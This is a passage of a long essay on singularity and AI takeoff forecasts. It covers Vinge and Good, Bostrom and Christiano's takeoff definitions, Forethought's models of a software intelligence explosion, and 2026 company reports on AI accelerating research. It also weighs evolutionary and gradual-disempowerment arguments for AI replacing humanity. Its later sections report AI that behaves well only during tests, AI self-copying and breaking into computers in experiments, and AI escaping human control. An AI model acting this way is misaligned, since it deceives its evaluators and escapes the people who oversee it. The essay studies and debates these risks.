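By March 1993, when he addressed a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge expected minds greater than human within thirty years, not centuries away as he had earlier. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range, writing that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come about in four ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that linking people to computers would be much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems on the human side. His best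 hope was that humans would become their own successors in this way.

Vinge expected the approach to be visible. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly. He thought the arrival itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only have been adjusting a few settings on a system that had never done anything interesting. A month or two later, or a day or two, people would be living in a "Posthuman era".

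He expected such speed because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials much faster again would be as far from people as people are from other animals. This is a good argument for a large change, but a weaker one for a change within days. An engineer who can imagine a thousand designs in an hour still has to find out which of them work, and many things can be tested reliably only in the world.

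Vinge distinguished two meanings of "beyond human". He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that only runs faster. Such a mind could be formidable, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years to plan an escape while a few minutes passed outside. But Vinge doubted that speed mattered most, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human intelligence as human intelligence differs from a dog's. Solomonoff's growing community requires only weak superhumanity, while Vinge's claim that prediction would fail depends mostly on the strong kind.

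He also described what people would see if the singularity never came. Most participants at a workshop in August 1992 had accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than anybody supposed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because designing better hardware would become too complex for people and no machine would be able to take over the work. There would be a golden age of very powerful equipment, but progress would end.

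### The dates that have passed

No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 1978, the date Good gave, or by the end of the century. Jastrow expected computers to begin matching human reasoning in the 1990s, and Moravec expected them to reach human level in 2010, but neither happened. The range Solomonoff thought likelier for a general theory of problem solving also ended in 2010, but his outer limit is 2035 and his infinity point is a year later. At the end of 2026, Moravec's later date, in the 2030s, is still ahead, and Vinge's range has four years left.

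The missed dates do not refute the claim that the change would be sudden, because the machines that were supposed to set it off did not yet exist. But they are a reason to doubt the forecasters' judgement. Someone who badly underestimated the work needed to build the first intelligent machine may, for the same reasons, have underestimated the work needed to improve it.

In Solomonoff's model, the predicted date of the change can shift much more than its suddenness. He thought the price of computing halved every four years, but Moravec's measurements put it at about two. Using Moravec's figure in Solomonoff's equation, with everything else unchanged, shortens the run-up to infinity from eleven years to seven, starting in 2005. The infinity point moves from 2036 to about 2012, but the curve keeps the same shape. It did not appear in 2012 because the equation depends on a program as good as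 a human scientist, and no one had written one.

The change might even be more sudden if it came late. Vinge thought that finding the right software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first successful program would then have much more speed than it needed from the start, and a longer search would increase the surplus.

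## How do their assumptions differ from today's fast and slow takeoff debate?

Vinge's surplus of speed is now called hardware overhang, and people still cite it to argue that takeoff would be sudden. The debate has become more exact, as participants have tried to define what would count as fast and have turned Good's explosion into a model whose outcome depends almost entirely on one number. In 2026 AI companies also began publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, which provide some evidence to compare with the model.

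### What counts as fast

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a machine of roughly human intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom was interested in speed because it limits how people can respond. In a takeoff of a few days, nobody could pass a law or even properly debate what to do, so people would have to rely on whatever precautions they had already taken.

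Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), based on the economy instead of the machine. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is fast. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would require growth about six times today's rate.

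Suppose world output starts at 100. If it rises to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years and reaches 400 a year later, the takeoff is slow. If it rises to 103, 107, 112 and 118 over four years and then jumps to 236 a year later, the takeoff is fast, because no four-year doubling had finished before the one-year doubling began.

The same takeoff can be fast under one definition and slow under the other. If AI weaker than people set off a ten-year economic boom, and the first human-level machine then became superintelligent in a weekend, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. The labels would be reversed if machines took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, but governments kept them out of the economy until the last year. A five-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but many people now call it slow.

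### Jumps and slopes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been predicting a sudden takeoff for years, made his most careful case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much smarter a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size between the early relatives of humans and modern people. Natural selection kept favouring bigger brains even though they need a lot of energy, so the returns from larger brains can't have fallen off sharply along the way. Natural selection was no better at designing brains after producing human ones, but machines that design machines would become better designers as they improved. Yudkowsky concluded that a process that was steady without this feedback could become explosive with it.

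Yudkowsky used prehistory better than Good did in his lizard example, because he asked whether progress had slowed, not just how long it took. Christiano still thought the comparison was misleading, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on knowledge. Once some apes lived in a way that rewarded those abilities, they could improve quickly because there had been so little selection for them before. AI companies constantly try to make their systems useful, so Christiano saw less reason to expect them to neglect an ability that much. He also argued that a machine that is mediocre at improving AI will exist before one that is excellent at it, and that companies will use the mediocre one.

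The economist Robin Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky on the blog they shared in 2008. Hanson thought most progress comes from many small innovations, spread across firms that copy one another, trade and hire each other's staff. He therefore thought one project was very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. But he did think growth could speed up sharply. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he pointed out that the economy doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and about every fifteen years in the industrial era, and he suggested that another such change could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. That might well count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, but Hanson denied that a single machine or company would bring it about alone.

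### The number that decides

Yudkowsky's argument needs the same premise that Good left unargued, that making further improvements doesn't get harder faster than the AI systems making them get better. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify this premise in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They use *r*, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Software here means everything about an AI system except its chips, and its performance is roughly how much a given set of chips can do with it. If total effort doubled three times and software became sixteen times better, which is four doublings, *r* would be 4/3.

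Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Each time performance doubles, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. This comes to less than 1 when *r* is above 1, and progress speeds up.

When *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.3 and the third 4.8. When *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so the second takes 7.1 months and the third 8.5. The table continues both cases to ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, and includes some other cases.

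| *r* | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years and 5 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 256 years | over 500 years |

The first three doublings take 16 months when *r* = 1.2 and 22 months when *r* = 0.8. Someone living through either case could easily mistake it for the other.

Good and Solomonoff both assumed that each doubling takes no more research than the last, which makes *r* infinite. Current estimates are far lower. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), also for Forethought, starts from AI that can automate AI research completely and uses a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden expected *r* to fall as software neared the limits of what any program can do. They estimated about a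 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The range matters more than the central value because the feedback dies away at 0.4 but runs out of control within a year or two at 3.6. The estimate also relies on records from years when companies were buying many more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research.

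### Chips and experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so research needs chips as well as thought. If the two contribute equally, doubling the thinking without adding chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling of performance would then take 1.26 times as long as the last. Progress would slow rather than accelerate, and ten doublings would take about seventeen years instead of three.

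Davidson replied that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and that researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Small experiments are less useful for ideas that researchers can test only at full size. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the spending of leading AI companies to estimate how easily the companies could replace computing power with research staff. In one version of their calculation, companies could do so readily, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the largest models, they could hardly do so at all. Whether a software explosion is possible may therefore depend on how well researchers can predict the results of big training runs from small ones.

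Training also slows progress, because even a very fast thinker has to wait three months for the result of a three-month run. More efficient methods should shorten the runs.

### What the companies reported in late 2026

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much research AI agents can finish without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run but only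 25 per cent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

This unevenness slows the whole process. If agents did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast, and better agents wouldn't help unless they took over some of the remaining fifth. In September, OpenAI had already named hard-to-automate tasks and computing power as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

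Coming up with ideas still falls mostly in that remaining fifth, though perhaps not for long. The researchers who worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

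More research activity doesn't have to mean faster progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, compares two rates of improvement on an index that combines many tests. On OpenAI's version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation that devised the index, put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, a small difference compared with a doubling in what agents can do alone.

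Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company's index had been rising by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091, but the difference could have been chance. People still had to correct or add to about 88 per cent of code changes. These details come from another Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), which adds that part of the assessment was a survey of twelve senior staff.

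At the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster model development to recursive self-improvement, the current term for AI helping to build better AI. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports no measurement from the interview to compare with the October figures. Google had released four models in quick succession, but a company can also release models faster by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't strictly conflict with the October report, since a 30 per cent rise that was too small to be sure of in October might have become clear by the end of November. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost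 all code at Google*.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, eleven weeks with its internal data. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

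METR estimated a doubling overall, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" for going faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

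Staff who used the newest internal model told METR that they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. This is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that has only doubled. They may overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may have become much faster at work that was never holding research back. Some of the effect may also not have reached finished models yet. METR gathered these answers through informal polls and interviews, so they are its least reliable figures.

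Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that *r* is above 1, because a better tool can raise the pace of progress once without making it keep rising. Showing that the feedback sustains itself would require progress to keep speeding up after a company stopped adding chips and people, and none of these companies has stopped adding them.

### A sudden bend in the curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text before any further training. Developers measure this with loss, which falls as prediction improves. The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

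OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* ties these losses to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.70, though it doesn't know which. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

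A sevenfold speedup on this measure doesn't imply a sevenfold speedup overall, because the flat part of the curve hides a lot of progress. Training models to reason step by step made them far more capable in 2024 and 2025 without lowering the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI makes the opposite point about the future, that as loss nears its unknown floor, small reductions will correspond to larger gains in ability.

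A more ordinary explanation for the bend could be that OpenAI was catching up. According to LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from about March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated research. OpenAI's account is similar. It credits the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If the cause was a backlog of research, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used it up.

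The mathematical results don't fully fit either side of the older argument. Loss had been falling for years, as Christiano would expect, but the ability to solve open problems appeared so abruptly that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the experience "deeply surreal". He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. However, ideas about training are harder to check than mathematical proofs because they usually require a training run.

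Earlier in 2026, METR directly tested whether AI models could improve training, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively, while some older models didn't make it any faster. METR roughly estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best models therefore roughly matched people on small budgets, but people were still better value on large ones. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

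Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than the benchmarks suggest, and that the length of the tasks agents can reliably complete there is growing more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. He is probably right about those forecasts, but agents can fall short of a forecast that superintelligence will arrive next year and still be improving very quickly.

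### From a line of descent to a laboratory

Most of the early writers on self-design imagined each machine designing its successor. Campbell's F-1 builds F-2, and Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better one. In 2026, the improvement is in a research process that involves both people and machines. At OpenAI, people choose most of the directions while agents write code and monitor experiments, and no earlier model designs the next model's training run by itself. Solomonoff came closest to this among the early writers, because his equation counted people and machines as one community.

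Good imagined machines designing their successors, so he could treat the arrival of the first machine able to do this as the start of the explosion. When AI instead takes over research one kind of task at a time, there is no such starting point, and the period before human level runs into the period after it. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, but human level is hard to date when models already settle open problems in mathematics and still fail at three-quarters of some programming jobs.

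The measurements have changed too. Jastrow and Moravec compared computers with brains, which could at best tell them when a machine might equal a person. Researchers now try to measure the pace of improvement itself, and their answers depend on what they count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), at METR, estimated from the same figure that researchers were more than twice as productive. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

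World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone one. By Christiano's definition, neither kind of takeoff has happened.

### What is scarce

Moravec thought that AI lacked computing power, and McCarthy thought that it lacked ideas. Today's situation partly fits both views. Mint reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026. That is about twice what Moravec thought enough computers to match a brain would cost in 1978, though a dollar was worth much more then. There are now too few chips to test all the ideas that people and AI agents can think of, and too little good judgement about which ones to test.

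Several obstacles that mattered to the early writers are now rarely discussed. Čapek's robots lacked the formula for making more robots, Butler's machines needed people to fuel and repair them, and Good worried about whether anyone would pay. The change is partly due to software. People can copy a program in seconds, so the modern model can leave out factories until growth reaches the limits of existing chips. But machines still depend on people to build power stations, and a software explosion would not by itself change that.

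### Can anyone steer?

The Erewhonians gave up their machines, but Moravec thought competition made any such choice impossible. In 2026, AI companies have shown a little of the restraint he ruled out. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits on loss, which developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. No early writer suggested tying a slowdown to a measured quantity, and few had a quantity they could have used.

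AI companies still face competition, as Butler's mill owners did. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its pace of AI improvement, while METR was finding that his own company had roughly doubled that pace. Zvi quotes Anthropic's share sale filing, in which the company states that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

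Steering also depends on noticing the acceleration in time. Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe it had reached that point, but METR concluded that the company's public report understated the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month delay in noticing allows as much progress as six months did before. A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee control, because people can lose influence gradually, but it gives them more chances to discover that they have misread the figures.

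### Butler's clock

The early writers used units of time ranging from Butler's millennia to Good's months. Today's researchers compare rates of progress from year to year, and sometimes from month to month. When they call a takeoff slow, they usually mean it would take several years.

Butler would have called Christiano's slow takeoff sudden. It includes a four-year doubling of world output, which was taking something like seventy years to double in the middle of the nineteenth century, when Butler already thought machinery was advancing at an alarming rate. If the "last five minutes" in the *Erewhon* treatise stood for the three centuries of invention it condemns, a year would last one second and the four-year doubling would last four seconds.

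The Erewhonians who were content to be ruled by machines assumed the change would come so slowly that no one person would live to see much of it. By contrast, a child who started school when Christiano's four-year doubling began would still be in school when the one-year doubling came.

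## Does evolution imply that machines will replace humanity?

Machines could surpass people without replacing them, even in the most sudden takeoff. Many early writers relied on evolution to explain why replacement would follow. They reasoned that because machines change much faster than living things, machines would surpass people and then replace them. Some added that this would be a good thing. Each conclusion needs more support than the previous one provides. The argument also assumes that machines evolve in something like Darwin's sense.

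### Do machines meet Darwin's conditions?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection without mentioning genes. Individuals must vary, they must pass their differences on, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems will meet all three. For inheritance, he required only that each version resemble earlier ones, so one company copying another's design counts.

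| | Butler's steam engines | Moravec's robots | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Engineers try different designs | Machines alter their own designs | Companies train different models, and customers adapt them |
| Inheritance | Makers reuse earlier drawings and parts | Factories copy stored designs | Companies reuse code, data and earlier models |
| Differences in reproduction | Mill owners order more of the better engines | Settlements with more machines grow faster | Companies run more copies of the models customers prefer |
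| Who controls the copying | People | Machines, once they can reproduce unaided | People, apart from some experiments |

All of these machines meet the conditions, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own example is web browsers, which nobody expects to replace humanity. Internet Explorer fell out of use after it could no longer handle newer websites, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome. The conditions imply that some variants will become more common, but they don't determine which traits those variants will have or whether selection causes most of the change.

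An equation published by George Price in 1970, which Hendrycks cites, separates selection from other causes of change:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. E means an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The Cov term measures selection, and the E term measures changes made in copying.

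Suppose a town has five old steam engines that get 10 units of work from a ton of coal and five newer ones that get 20. The average is 15. Mill owners order one copy of each old engine and three of each newer one. If the makers copy the engines exactly, the next generation averages 17.5, and selection accounts for the whole gain of 2.5. If the makers also improve every engine they build by 4 units, the average rises to 21.5, and redesign has contributed more of the gain (4 units) than selection (2.5).

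Engineers can improve machines mostly through planned changes, whereas copying errors in living things are accidental and more often harmful than helpful. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about AI in *The Selfish Machine*, using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so accidents supply little variety. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large, planned changes. Estep (2026) adds in *Instrumental succession* that AI largely or entirely lacks the large populations and mortal generations on which natural selection usually works.

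AI models therefore evolve mainly in the way that Butler's engines did, and not as Marshall's imagined machines would have.

### From faster change to replacement

The best-supported part of the argument is that machines change faster than organisms. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over eighty years, a million generations would last 42 minutes each, and a billion would last two and a half seconds each. A large model takes months to train, so those figures make sense only for smaller changes, such as a program editing its own code. But even one new model a year is far faster than human reproduction.

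Fast change doesn't imply that machines will surpass people. For centuries, watches changed faster than any animal but still only told the time. To surpass people, machines have to improve at the things people do and continue past the human level. In 1863 Butler assumed that they would. The case is much stronger for AI, because companies deliberately improve it at intellectual work and models already settle open problems in mathematics. But this evidence comes from engineering and doesn't depend on the theory of evolution.

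Machines could also surpass people without replacing them, just as humans are more intelligent than ants but have not replaced them. Joost Rekveld, a Dutch artist who reprints Butler's letter online, questions whether people hold the supremacy that machines are supposed to inherit, arguing that ants, worms and plankton have a greater total weight.

Gorillas are a more worrying comparison. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that their survival now depends on humans, a more intelligent relative. People wanted the gorillas' land and had the power to take it, without needing to be better at living as gorillas do. An argument for replacement therefore has to explain why machines, or the people and institutions that use them, would take resources or decisions away from everyone else, and a faster rate of evolution doesn't explain this.

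Whether machines *should* replace people is a separate question. It depends on what is worth preserving, which no measurement of speed or ability can determine.

### Evolution has no direction

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its circumstances, whether or not it is complex or intelligent. Tapeworms, for example, lost the gut their ancestors had, because an animal that lives inside another animal's gut can do without its own. According to Boudry and Friederich, many early predictions assumed that natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence, which might make an intelligent machine look like the next stage.

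This is a good reason to stop calling machines the next step in evolution, but the forecast could still be true. Machines can improve in one direction for a long time because people want them to, much as racehorses became faster without any general law that animals must do so. Such a trend depends on what people want and can afford. Moravec's appeal to the whole history of life made the trend seem much harder to interrupt.

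### Dogs, fighting dogs and strays

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI even if people choose which systems to keep, although artificial selection can also produce something harmless, as it did with spaniels. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to survive, even if it has no desire to. Similarly, a company whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a rival whose AI must never break it.

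Boudry and Friederich reply that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from evolution in the wild. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and over generations dogs became obedient. The result depends on who controls reproduction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and inclined to flatter its users.

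Hendrycks partly anticipated this. He thinks breeders have little real choice, because a company that picks a safer but less effective AI loses to one that doesn't. Laurence Manning joked about the same idea in his story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), which Taylor and Dorin describe. Its alien robots are amused that people consider themselves the masters of machines when people do all the work of improving them.

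Competition does limit what buyers can choose, but even a desperate buyer wants a machine that does what it is told. This preference offers some protection against disobedient AI, though not against AI that obeys someone dangerous. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, noting that people have also bred fighting dogs and that an army might select AI for killing.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, so an AI that puts somebody out of work by doing their job can count as selfish without intending to be. Boudry and Friederich note that one could similarly describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cleverly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders. In this weak sense, Hendrycks may well be right that AIs will be selfish, but he has given little reason to expect them to scheme against people.

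His better argument is that selectors can make mistakes. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more on the road. An AI might also behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but if training produced selfishness by accident and tests failed to detect it, later models might inherit it.

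Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers have to judge complex systems largely by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A dog breeder who misses a rare vicious puppy can correct the mistake later, but a single such failure in a powerful AI might leave no chance to correct it.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI would become dangerous if it escaped human control and reproduced by itself. Müller and colleagues call this an "ecosystem" scenario in their paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They contrast it with a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what to copy. Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953) moves from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario when military robots become too dangerous for their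 designers to approach, and the designers leave them to reproduce unsupervised.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that real AI is further from that point than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and, in other experiments, by breaking into computers. Those experiments matter because people are supposed to control the copying. But an exact copy adds no variation, so copying alone does not start Darwinian evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable tests for when a system has become able to evolve. Such tests would also give the two sides a more definite question to debate.

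### Replacement by obedient machines

Machines could displace people even if every machine did what it was told. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plot by AI. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run, and that AI could remove that need.

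In the United States, about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Companies need workers, and wages make those workers customers whose wishes matter. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies' profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Culture's dependence on people is a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. It might last longer if machines could spread it.

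These losses could reinforce one another. If people had no wages, the government could give them an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

The dispute about dogs and wolves hardly affects this argument, because an obedient and helpful AI would be easier to put in charge of a company or a ministry than a disobedient one. Butler's Erewhonian writer had reached a similar conclusion about useful machines.

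Estep describes how people already act on behalf of AI. Theorists had expected advanced AI to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources to reach some final goal. In his view, today's language models have no such goal, but their owners guard them from theft, improve them, and buy them chips and electricity. He expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI as a side effect of this work, perhaps eventually all of them.

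Kulveit and colleagues also fill a gap in Moravec's competition argument. In his example of two space settlements, the slower one's share of the total shrank almost to nothing, but he never showed why its inhabitants would become poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of share "relative disempowerment" and use "absolute disempowerment" for when people struggle to meet basic needs. Competition for scarce resources, such as land, is one possible cause of absolute disempowerment.

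Moravec's growth rates can illustrate the difference. Suppose that people and machines share one planet, that total output doubles every five years, and that land rent stays a constant share of output. A woman's income doubles every ten years, and she initially spends a tenth of it on land for her house and food. After 33 years, her income is about ten times as large, but the same land costs about a hundred times as much and takes all of her income. She could afford plenty of the goods that machines make cheaply, but not a place to live.

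She would be safe if she owned the land, or a large enough share in the machines, as long as the state kept protecting her property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state with little need of its citizens would keep serving their interests. Moravec also expected machines to do most of their expanding in space, where they would not compete for land on Earth. So his competition argument gives a reason to expect pressure on people, but the outcome depends on what people own and whether governments protect them.

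*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That is a lot to assume, because people losing their wages would still have votes for some time and could strike or sabotage data centres. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the need for taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

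### Can people refuse?

Two critics of the 1970s thought people gave up too easily. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, discussed Butler's 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to Rekveld, Mumford took the letter seriously except for its closing call to destroy every machine. Mumford ended his book by telling readers they could leave their technological prison as soon as they chose to.

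At MIT in the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. He wrote that belief in inevitability tranquillises the conscience because it frees everyone from responsibility. He also thought that society had not needed computers to survive after the Second World War, and that they became indispensable only once institutions had reorganised around them.

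Weizenbaum's history helps explain why refusing is easier early on, but it doesn't address Moravec's argument, because a country that refuses alone could still fall behind one that doesn't. Mumford's image of a prisoner walking out fits an individual, but competing countries would have to refuse together and trust one another to keep refusing.

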